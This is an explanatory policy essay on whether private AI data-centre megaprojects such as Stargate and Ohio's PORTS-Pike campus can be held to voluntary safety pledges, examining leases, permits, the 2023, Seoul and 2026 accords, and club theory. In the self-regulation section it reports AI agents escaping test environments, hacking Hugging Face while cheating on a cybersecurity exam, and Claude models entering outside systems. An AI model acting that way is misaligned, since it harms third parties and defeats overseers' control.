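# Can private AI megaprojects be held to public safety commitments without binding government oversight?

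## Who builds AI megaprojects and who answers for their safety

An AI megaproject is a programme of data centres, which are warehouses of networked computers, that costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and exists mainly to train and run the most capable AI models. Training is the computation that turns an untrained model into a working one, and for the largest models it occupies huge numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. Private companies plan, finance and own most of this infrastructure. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have made many public statements about how they will keep those models safe, most of which no law required. Can anyone hold them to those statements if no government body has the power to?

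Holding a company to a commitment takes a stated duty, someone who can see whether the company meets it, and a consequence if it does not. If a developer says only that it takes biological risk seriously, it has stated no duty that anyone could catch it breaking. If it promises to test each new model for help with making pathogens before release, it has stated a duty, but outsiders have to take its word as long as only its own staff see the results. If a newspaper then discovers that the company skipped the tests, and the only consequence is brief bad publicity, the commitment was weak, however well the company drafted it.

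A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. A company that breaks one faces consequences only if customers or investors react, staff resign, or legislators lose patience. The threat of regulation can make companies comply before any law exists. Companies that pledge together are also tempted to free ride, enjoying the reputation of the pledge without keeping it.

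Binding government oversight combines a legal safety duty with a public body that can demand information and penalise breaches. It is called statutory oversight when a legislature creates both. Under self-regulation, companies or their associations write, monitor and enforce their own rules. A public-private partnership is an intermediate arrangement in which government tests, buys from, hosts or supports a project, and may attach conditions, without imposing a general legal duty.

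General law applies to AI companies even without a dedicated regulator or an AI statute. Consumer protection law forbids them to deceive customers, tort law lets people sue over injuries caused by carelessness, and contract law lets the parties to an agreement enforce it against each other. But these laws don't provide ongoing supervision. Courts act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, usually after the harm has occurred, and they have no inspectors on site while a model trains.

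### Stargate

President Trump unveiled Stargate, the best-known of the megaprojects, in January 2025, alongside Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*, describes it as a private joint venture that intended to invest up to $500 billion over four years in American data centres and their energy supply, with Oracle as the main cloud provider. Stargate now looks more like a shared name for several sites than a single project, and each site has its own mix of infrastructure partners. These are the companies that finance, build, own, power, equip or operate the data centres a frontier developer uses.

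At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the campus and Oracle operates it as part of its cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). OpenAI is the customer. In New Mexico, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. A company can therefore train a model on chips that another company owns.

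The initial Stargate plan was for 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). New York City's power demand peaks at about that level.

The sites are at very different stages. In March 2026, two of Abilene's eight buildings were running, and Oracle expected the other six by mid-year, which would bring the total to roughly 1.2 gigawatts. That same month, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge the campus to about 2 gigawatts but kept a separate agreement for 4.5 gigawatts at other sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). One of those sites is in Michigan, where Cleanview counted 461 megawatts of new construction starting in October. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* cites Epoch AI projections that two more campuses, in New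 Mexico and at Shackelford in Texas, will cost about $60 billion each and be the largest in the world by computing power in 2030. OpenAI paused the British branch of the programme in April, citing electricity prices and regulatory uncertainty.

### The Ohio campus

Some of the same companies are behind a far larger plan in Pike County, Ohio. AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a 10-gigawatt data centre at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a decommissioned uranium enrichment works, and called the arrangement a public-private partnership. On 17 August OpenAI announced that it had leased the campus, now called PORTS-Pike. The 10-gigawatt figure is for new power generation, of which about 8 gigawatts will reach the computers.

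OpenAI is the tenant for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) said it took the space to meet its long-term need to train frontier models and rising demand for its products. It starts paying only when finished capacity is ready to rent, and it expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028. In *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, Salley (2026) found that the landlord's registration statement for its stock market listing describes a separate lease for each of 17 buildings, each involving an OpenAI affiliate, so the company named on a lease may not be the one that made a safety pledge.

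The landlord is SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, which will build, own and operate the data centre. "Operate" seems to mean running the building, its power and its cooling, since NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes OpenAI as the operator of the computing inside. In September, SB Energy told prospective investors that it had no data centre capacity in operation and that construction of the Ohio campus had not begun, Latitude Media reported.

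Nvidia supplies all the AI computing equipment and also provides financial backing for the tenant, OpenAI. Frontier developers have grown faster than their credit, and a landlord about to spend tens of billions of dollars wants assurance that someone will pay if the tenant cannot. Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion, well under the roughly $250 billion it had considered, according to Fortune (2026). The backing applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts and takes effect in phases as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia says it covers defined portions of the lease and power payments, plus a commitment on the site's residual value. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) relays press reports that if OpenAI gave up the lease, no other tenant appeared and SB Energy had to sell, Nvidia would make up the lost value, up to the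 cap. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, according to The State of AI's account of Nvidia's securities filing. Nvidia can choose to extend its support to the remaining capacity, and if it declines, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, as SiliconANGLE reported from SB Energy's prospectus.

SB Energy and SoftBank have committed to build at least 10 gigawatts of electricity generation. Most of it will burn natural gas, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a trade agreement. They are partnering with the regional utility, AEP Ohio, on the grid, and the plan includes $4.2 billion of upgrades and new transmission lines.

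These companies also own pieces of one another. OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in SB Energy in January (OpenAI, 2026). Nvidia has committed another $1.5 billion, and OpenAI holds warrants (rights to buy shares) worth $5.5 billion. "They're basically all bankrolling each other," the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh said in Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*. A landlord with these financial ties has little desire for a dispute with its tenant.

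The guarantee does well against the requirements for holding a company to its word. It has a dollar cap and defined obligations, and Nvidia had to disclose it to the securities regulator. SB Energy would have a strong reason to sue over a missed payment. All of this rests on contract and securities law, without an AI regulator, so private parties can bind one another over a megaproject when they want to. Here they have chosen to make binding commitments about money, electricity and chips. Neither OpenAI's announcement of the lease nor NVIDIA (2026) attaches any condition about how OpenAI tests or safeguards the models it will train there.

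### Permits for the site, and the model inside it

Public bodies have plenty of say over the campus's construction. According to its permitting notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, SB Energy expects to need a US Army Corps of Engineers permit for work on about 2,700 acres of private land, and the permit process includes a federal environmental review and a consultation about protected bats. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which licenses large power plants and transmission lines in the state, scheduled an October hearing on a 51-mile transmission line to the campus (Salley 2026, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*). It has scheduled another for 10 December on a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant next to the old enrichment works.

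These powers can stop a project. The board may not certify a power plant of 50 megawatts or more unless it finds, among other things, that the plant does the least environmental harm that technology and economics allow, complies with air and water pollution rules and serves the public interest, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *Nuclear Siting Process In Ohio* (2026). The state's environmental agency can also block a plant. The developer of a gas plant for another large data centre, in northwest Ohio, could not start building without an air permit from the agency, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Permit Hearing Broadens Ohio Data Center Debate* (2026).

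But each body rules only on its own question, and their decisions may not agree. In the Ohio village of Ashville, voters rejected their council's deal with a data centre developer by 1,469 to 331 on 3 November 2026. Sixteen days later, the siting board approved the developer's gas plant, according to Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*. In Pike County, the board itself pointed out that it has jurisdiction over the power plant but no authority over the approval of the data centre the plant will supply, according to O'Connell's *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*.

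The county is bargaining over the data centre instead. On 18 November its commissioners approved a term sheet under which SB Energy would pay up to $300 million upfront, and up to $1.5 billion over time in place of the property taxes that the county would waive on the buildings. Tackett (2026), in *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*, stresses that the document is non-binding and that nobody has signed a final agreement. The county will be able to sue over these terms only if they become part of a signed contract.

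OpenAI has voluntarily promised that the project will pay for its own power and grid connections, recirculate its cooling water and favour local workers, and that OpenAI will publish a yearly report on hiring, community investment, water and energy. The project has also adopted the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which concerns other customers' electricity bills, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. In November OpenAI published a general framework for its data centres, which adds financial assurances in case it shrinks or cancels a project. The framework applies to "the campuses we own and operate", as quoted in Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*, but SB Energy owns and operates the Ohio site. Read literally, the framework does not cover that site, which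 is OpenAI's biggest lease, although the August promises include some of the same commitments.

Pike County residents will therefore have a report on how much water the campus uses, and perhaps one day a contract to enforce. They will learn nothing from these proceedings about whether the model in training there could help someone build a weapon. The gas plant needs several approvals while the model may need none, because siting law developed around harms near the site, such as smoke, noise and drained wells. A model trained in Ohio can do damage anywhere, and OpenAI could just as well train it in Texas, so a siting board would be a poor judge of it.

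### Which partners have promised anything about models

That leaves the frontier developer's voluntary commitments, which most of the infrastructure partners have not made. The White House published two lists of companies that made voluntary AI safety commitments in 2023. OpenAI was on the July list, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia was one of eight companies that joined in September. Oracle, SoftBank, SB Energy, Crusoe and AEP are on neither list. Even Nvidia's commitments cover only the models it develops itself, not those its customers train on its chips.

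The company that makes safety commitments is most clearly separate from the company that owns the data centres in projects like Stargate. Google and Microsoft train models and also own some of the largest data centres now running, so in their case the same company can make the commitments and own the facilities.

The argument for asking landlords and chip suppliers to make promises about AI models is that they have leverage. OpenAI cannot train a frontier model without power, chips and a building, so whoever controls those could make safety a condition of supply. But owning a building gives a company no particular insight into the computation inside or skill at judging it, and nobody expects the owner of an office block to vouch for a tenant's products. SB Energy also tells investors it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", so enforcing such a condition would put its main source of income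 at risk.

The campus may also stay in use after OpenAI leaves. Nvidia says that if OpenAI stops using it, the capacity can go to another qualified customer, whether a cloud provider, a startup or a rival AI laboratory. Nvidia's chips, the gas plant and its permits would remain, but OpenAI's safety promises would no longer apply to the site. Unless the lease included safety conditions, the only promises covering the site would be those the next tenant had made.

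## What the companies have promised since 2023

Frontier developers have made their main joint promises in four documents. Three are about the models: the commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, those made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026. The fourth, a pledge from March 2026, is about who pays for data centres' electricity. It does nothing for model safety, but landlords and utilities such as SB Energy and AEP Ohio have backed it, and it has a clearer route to enforcement than the others.

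| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Power-cost pledge, 2026 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 15 companies | 16 companies at first, more later | 7 companies at first, over 300 backers now | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| What they owe | Safety tests, security, a report on each significant new model | A safety framework with risk thresholds; no model whose risks stay above them | The full cost of new power and grid upgrades | Internal controls, a checking team, an external auditor, a board committee |
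| By when | Immediately | Framework by February 2025 | No date | No date at first; now 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | An auditor that each company hires |
| Published? | Yes, except dangerous details | Yes, except risky or commercially sensitive details | No duty to report | No duty to publish |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None | None |

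### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text, which has eight points. The companies promised to red-team new models, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, and to bring in outside experts for some of this work. Testers would check whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself.

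The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone who stole them could run the model. The companies agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new public release, covering the model's safety evaluations, main limitations and adversarial testing results. Other commitments are much vaguer, such as working towards sharing information about risks, or building AI that helps with cancer and climate change.

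The testing and reporting duties apply to public releases. A developer that trains a model and uses it only inside the company does not have to report on it, although it still has to protect the weights. The duties also cover only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that frontier means the best models of July 2023, the commitment covers almost every serious model since then. If it moves with each release, the commitment does not cover a new model that is only the second best in the world.

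Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had accepted some outside oversight without any detail on who would audit them or hold them accountable. The Biden administration presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but did not specify whose regulations. Congress is still considering a bill, but several states have passed laws on transparency plans and incident reports, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company could now argue that those laws have ended its 2023 promise, though critics could dispute this.

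### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, from 16 companies. The signatories included most of the big American developers, among them xAI, which had not signed in 2023, as well as companies from other countries, such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title (2024).

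The companies repeated most of the 2023 list, and each also promised to publish a safety framework before the AI summit in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards it will apply in response. Each framework had to set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also had to explain how the company chose the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

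This is the most demanding promise in any of the four documents. A company that kept it might have to abandon a model after spending billions of dollars on the computers that trained it. But the company decides whether the promise applies, because it sets the threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate", runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. To check a suspected breach, an outsider would need the test results and the company's reasoning about the safeguards. The company may withhold both from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. It should still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government, but those bodies gain no power to act on what they see.

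The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explain the change publicly. This was reasonable in 2024, because the science of testing models for dangerous capabilities was young and a permanent threshold might have been badly wrong. But it also means that a company whose model is approaching a threshold can raise the threshold, publish its reasons, and arguably still comply with the wording of the commitment. Critics would at least be able to see the change, which the 2023 text did not guarantee.

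### The power-cost pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's five-part *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) on 4 March 2026. They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power generation their data centres need and to pay its full cost. They also agreed to pay for grid upgrades, and for power brought online for them whether or not they used it. They would hire and train local people, and offer their backup generators to the grid during shortages "whenever possible".

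In July, Trump extended the pledge to governors, utilities and data centre developers, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026). The 23 governors who signed, including Ohio's Mike DeWine, promised to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page now lists more than 300 organisations, including SB Energy, AEP Ohio and Crusoe, but not Anthropic or Nvidia.

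In the pledge, the companies "agree to protect" consumers from price hikes, but Trump's proclamation *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), issued the same day, says they "guarantee" that data centres will not increase household electricity costs. The guarantee is hard to test because bills also rise with fuel prices and storm repairs, so someone would have to work out how much of an increase came from data centres. A company's payment for a particular transmission line is easier to trace.

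CEPR's *Expose the Heist* calls the pledge a "pinky swear" because nothing in it enforces the commitments. That is true, but electricity already has regulators. The companies promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and once a regulator approves such a rate or a utility signs a contract, the company owes the money like any other customer. A news report carried by SEJ, the Society of Environmental Journalists, also said when the pledge came out that utilities and regulators would have to turn it into something real. The White House answers doubts about enforcement by pointing out that the parties who set, charge and pay power prices have all signed. Their signatures aren't binding, but they come from the people who could write the promise into rates. No equivalent body is in place to make the Seoul thresholds binding.

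### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most recent joint promise is a one-page accord dating from 29 September 2026, when Trump hosted technology executives at a White House lunch. According to press reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Both signed, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

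Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch but did not sign the accord. Neither did the executives who attended from the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported that Apple was not at the lunch. Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable non-signers because both had signed all three earlier pledges. Nvidia's signature, like its 2023 one, covers only its own models.

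The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord. The first of the accord's "four layers of controls and audits" is a set of internal controls. The company uses them to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

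The Associated Press pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, published by WSVN, that some of this repeats what the companies already do or had already promised. The external auditor is new. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing of models before major releases, while under the accord an outsider examines the company's own safety procedures, which must also operate during training.

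The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company with weak controls that run as designed could therefore get a clean report. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories also did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so these may come later.

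The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish them. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that no agency supervises compliance and there are no penalties. Government testing of models before release is also voluntary and is covered separately by the executive order described in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

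The Accord also contains no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, though it does not withdraw that promise. Two weeks before the lunch, Amodei had called for permanent evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly committed to having them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The signed text provides only for an auditor and does not specify what access the auditor would have.

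The Accord's signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investments in American companies says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has failed to believe something. The official used to negotiate security agreements with private companies, which by law had to be verifiable and enforceable. This reading is slightly harsh, because the Accord ends by promising that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", though it gives no date.

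The companies supplied dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because this is only an aim, a company could miss the date and still claim to have kept its commitment. Each company can write its own internal standards, and there is no deadline for completing an audit.

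### Why the wording matters

The six companies promised in the Accord to have "robust internal controls", but the Accord does not define the term or provide a way to measure it. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed this out to readers soon after the signing, Nautilus reported. Without a definition or a measure, a company and its critics could disagree about whether it had kept the promise, and neither could prove the other wrong. Suppose one company's model broke into another firm's computers during a test. A critic could say that robust controls would have stopped the model, while the company could reply that its controls worked as intended because they detected the intrusion within an hour.

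The promise to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 is easier to check, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. A company that has not hired one has clearly broken its promise. It could refuse to answer, since it never promised to publish the name, but a refusal would stand out if its rivals named theirs.

A precise promise can still do very little for safety. A company could meet the auditor deadline with a firm that has three employees and no access to the company's most capable model. The Seoul promise to abandon a model that cannot be made safe enough would do far more if kept, but outsiders would have a much harder time finding out whether a company had broken it. A useful safety commitment needs both substance and a test that outsiders can apply, and the signatories' promises have mostly had only one of these.

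Nvidia gave a financial guarantee for the Ohio campus. Six weeks after OpenAI announced its lease there, Nvidia's chief executive signed a one-page statement on safety that included no amounts, thresholds or dates.

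## The case for letting the industry police itself

President Trump told reporters after the September lunch, "They're going to police themselves" (The Korea Times, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, 2026). He called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also said the country already has regulation "automatically" through the Justice Department and the FBI (Business Standard, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On this view, companies handle safety, police and prosecutors handle crime, and no new agency is needed.

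Mark Zuckerberg made more of a business argument, saying the Accord aims to assure customers that the technology "works in the way that we intend" and calling it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories wrote that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust with customers and the public, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. On this view, safety is part of making a product that people will buy. Dario Amodei, another signatory, sounded less settled, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", the Associated Press reported.

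Governments elsewhere have endorsed parts of this view. In February 2026 the United States and more than 80 other countries signed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk. The European Union also signed but kept its binding AI law, so signing did not commit anyone to relying on voluntary measures alone.

### Developers know the risks first

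A developer sees a new model before anyone else does. Its engineers watch the training, run the tests and read the logs, and they can stop work the same day they find a problem. A government inspector would have to get most of this information from them.

The best evidence for this argument comes from the days before the lunch. OpenAI announced that it had halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one of them escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. It then decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. No regulator ordered either step, and it is hard to see how one would have known in time.

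But OpenAI halted the work after an escape that was not its first. In July, a group of its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exam. OpenAI knew these models best, yet it had misjudged them twice in about ten weeks. The July mistake harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in the safeguards.

A company's expertise helps it see what could go wrong, but doesn't give it a reason to pay for preventing harm to someone else. If developers hold most of the knowledge, that could equally be a reason to make them share it as to let them police themselves. Drug companies, for example, know their own drugs best, and the law makes them give a regulator their trial results before they can sell anything.

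### Private rules can change faster

A statute takes a long time to put into effect because legislators have to agree on a text, an agency may have to write detailed rules, and companies may challenge those rules in court. By then the models may have changed. A law written around the chatbots of 2023 could easily have failed to cover agents that break out of their test environments.

The Accord's signatories moved much faster, promising within about two months of the Hugging Face breach to have controls that keep their models from hacking into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine linked that wording to incidents three of them had disclosed. The Accord's signatories also agreed to keep meeting to update their standards.

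Companies can loosen private rules just as quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety framework a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. It could do this without a vote. Legislation is slow to fix outdated rules, but that slowness also protects good rules from people who find them inconvenient. Legislators can also set a general duty in statute and let an agency revise the technical tests.

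Defenders reasonably reply that voluntary rules can serve as a trial run for law. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Companies would find out which controls work, and Congress could then require them of everyone. Companies would also have a reason to behave well in the meantime if they believed Congress would act. On the day of the signing, however, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. That weakened the threat of federal regulation but did not stop the states from regulating.

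### Rivals copy good practice

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before companies at the Seoul summit jointly promised to publish such frameworks. No law required any of this. Anthropic showed that a company could write down its thresholds without seriously harming its business, which gave other companies an example to copy and put pressure on them to explain themselves if they didn't.

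The Frontier Model Forum exists partly to speed up this copying. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

Companies may also have copied one another in admitting failures. After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests, and Meta then disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic and Meta might have come forward anyway, but it is harder for a company to justify staying silent after a rival has admitted a failure.

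Companies most readily copy safety practices that they can see and that cost little. A rival can read a published framework but can't see how many people check a model's logs at night. Bad practice can also spread by copying, since a company that sees a competitor drop an expensive precaution has less reason to keep its own.

Elon Musk suggested a stronger form of mutual influence, saying the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading its own. He has a point, because rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. But under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor instead.

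### The theory of clubs

A company may keep an expensive rule that nobody can force on it if doing so earns a good name that companies that don't follow the rule cannot claim. This explanation starts with the economist James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which covers benefits that members share and outsiders can't have, such as a private swimming pool. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski applied the idea to voluntary environmental schemes in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). Members of these schemes pay to meet standards stricter than the law requires, in return for this kind of good name. A scheme fails if the whole industry enjoys the good name, because then nobody needs to join, or if members can keep it while ignoring the rules.

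Simple algebra makes the second problem precise. Let *C* be the yearly cost to a company of keeping the rules, *B* the yearly value of membership, and *p* the probability that the club catches and expels a member that cheats. An honest member gains *B* − *C*, while a cheat can expect (1 − *p*)*B*, so honesty pays only if *pB* is at least *C*. If the safety work costs $200 million and membership is worth $500 million, the club needs at least a 40% chance of catching and expelling a cheat. If it never expels anyone, *p* is zero and cheating pays however valuable membership is. This calculation leaves out conscience and a company's own interest in avoiding accidents, both of which may matter a lot.

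The economist Edward Stringham defends private rule-making in *Private Governance* (2015) and describes a club that did enforce its rules. Courts in eighteenth-century London would not enforce many kinds of share deal, so the brokers, who met in coffee houses, shut out anyone who failed to pay. This worked partly because a defaulting broker's victims were other brokers, who noticed the missing money and could refuse to deal with him again. A careless AI developer mostly endangers people outside the industry, who cannot shut it out in this way. AI companies do share some risk, since one disaster could turn the public against all of them, as nuclear operators feared after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

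The Accord is weak as a club. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and its text does not deny them any benefit that signatories enjoy. The signatories also did not agree on any way to expel a member. The Frontier Model Forum has more to offer because it could share its members' warnings about threats only within the group. But expelling a careless developer would cut off the company that most needed those warnings.

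An industry body would have much more power over its members if membership gave them access to chips, credit and data-centre space. If suppliers dealt only with developers that had passed a common audit, an expelled company would soon struggle to train its next model. But suppliers that agreed to cut off a developer would lose a large customer and could face an antitrust suit.

### Who punishes carelessness

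Even without a club, a company with a bad safety record could lose business. Customers might switch to a rival, researchers might resign, investors might pay less for its shares and insurers might charge it more. A company that foresees these losses will take care in advance. Zuckerberg's argument about customers relies on this mechanism, which works in many markets. For example, a restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning will soon lose most of them, even if no inspector visits.

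OpenAI's sales are a less encouraging example. In September, two months after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI launched GPT-6 and sales surged, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Sales growth then stalled, which people familiar with the matter blamed largely on the lacklustre debut of the next model, GPT-6.2. Sales might have grown faster without the breach, so this doesn't prove that customers ignored it. But customers can't judge a model's safeguards for themselves, as they can its usefulness, and they have little reason to leave if a breach hurts somebody else.

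Employees know far more than the public about what happens inside an AI company. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) and continued towards its stock market listing. A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes a worried employee from the company making the decisions.

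Insurers are in some ways better placed than customers because they can ask to see test results before setting a premium. But they price risks from past losses, and frontier AI has had few. No insurer could cover the losses from a pandemic, either.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 looks like a natural test of the reputation argument. The company has built its reputation on safety, and a large group of people attacked that reputation just as investors were deciding what to pay for its shares.

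The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, which Anthropic itself warns is dangerous. They also said it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people signed on the first day (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026), and there were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #86*). The signatories included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

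Investors still paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's target range of $70 to $78, and the shares ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The price rose 17% on a day when the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell by about 2%. Around half of the institutions that wanted shares got none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Five days later the shares closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). By 3 December the price was 45% above the offer price, at about $120.

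The share price on the first day doesn't prove that investors don't care about safety, and the later fall wasn't necessarily a delayed punishment. The shares were not trading before the statement appeared, so there is no earlier price to compare, and nobody knows what they would have sold for without it. The main charges were also already known. Anthropic had changed its safety framework in February, and investors had had months to take that into account.

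The fall had other possible causes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions a wider sell-off in technology shares, worries about the cost of data centres and competition from cheaper models. Facebook's shares also dropped below their offer price on their second day of trading in 2012, so an early fall is weak evidence of what investors think about safety. After the fall, Anthropic's share price rose by almost half in nine days, and investors' opinion of its safety can hardly have improved that much.

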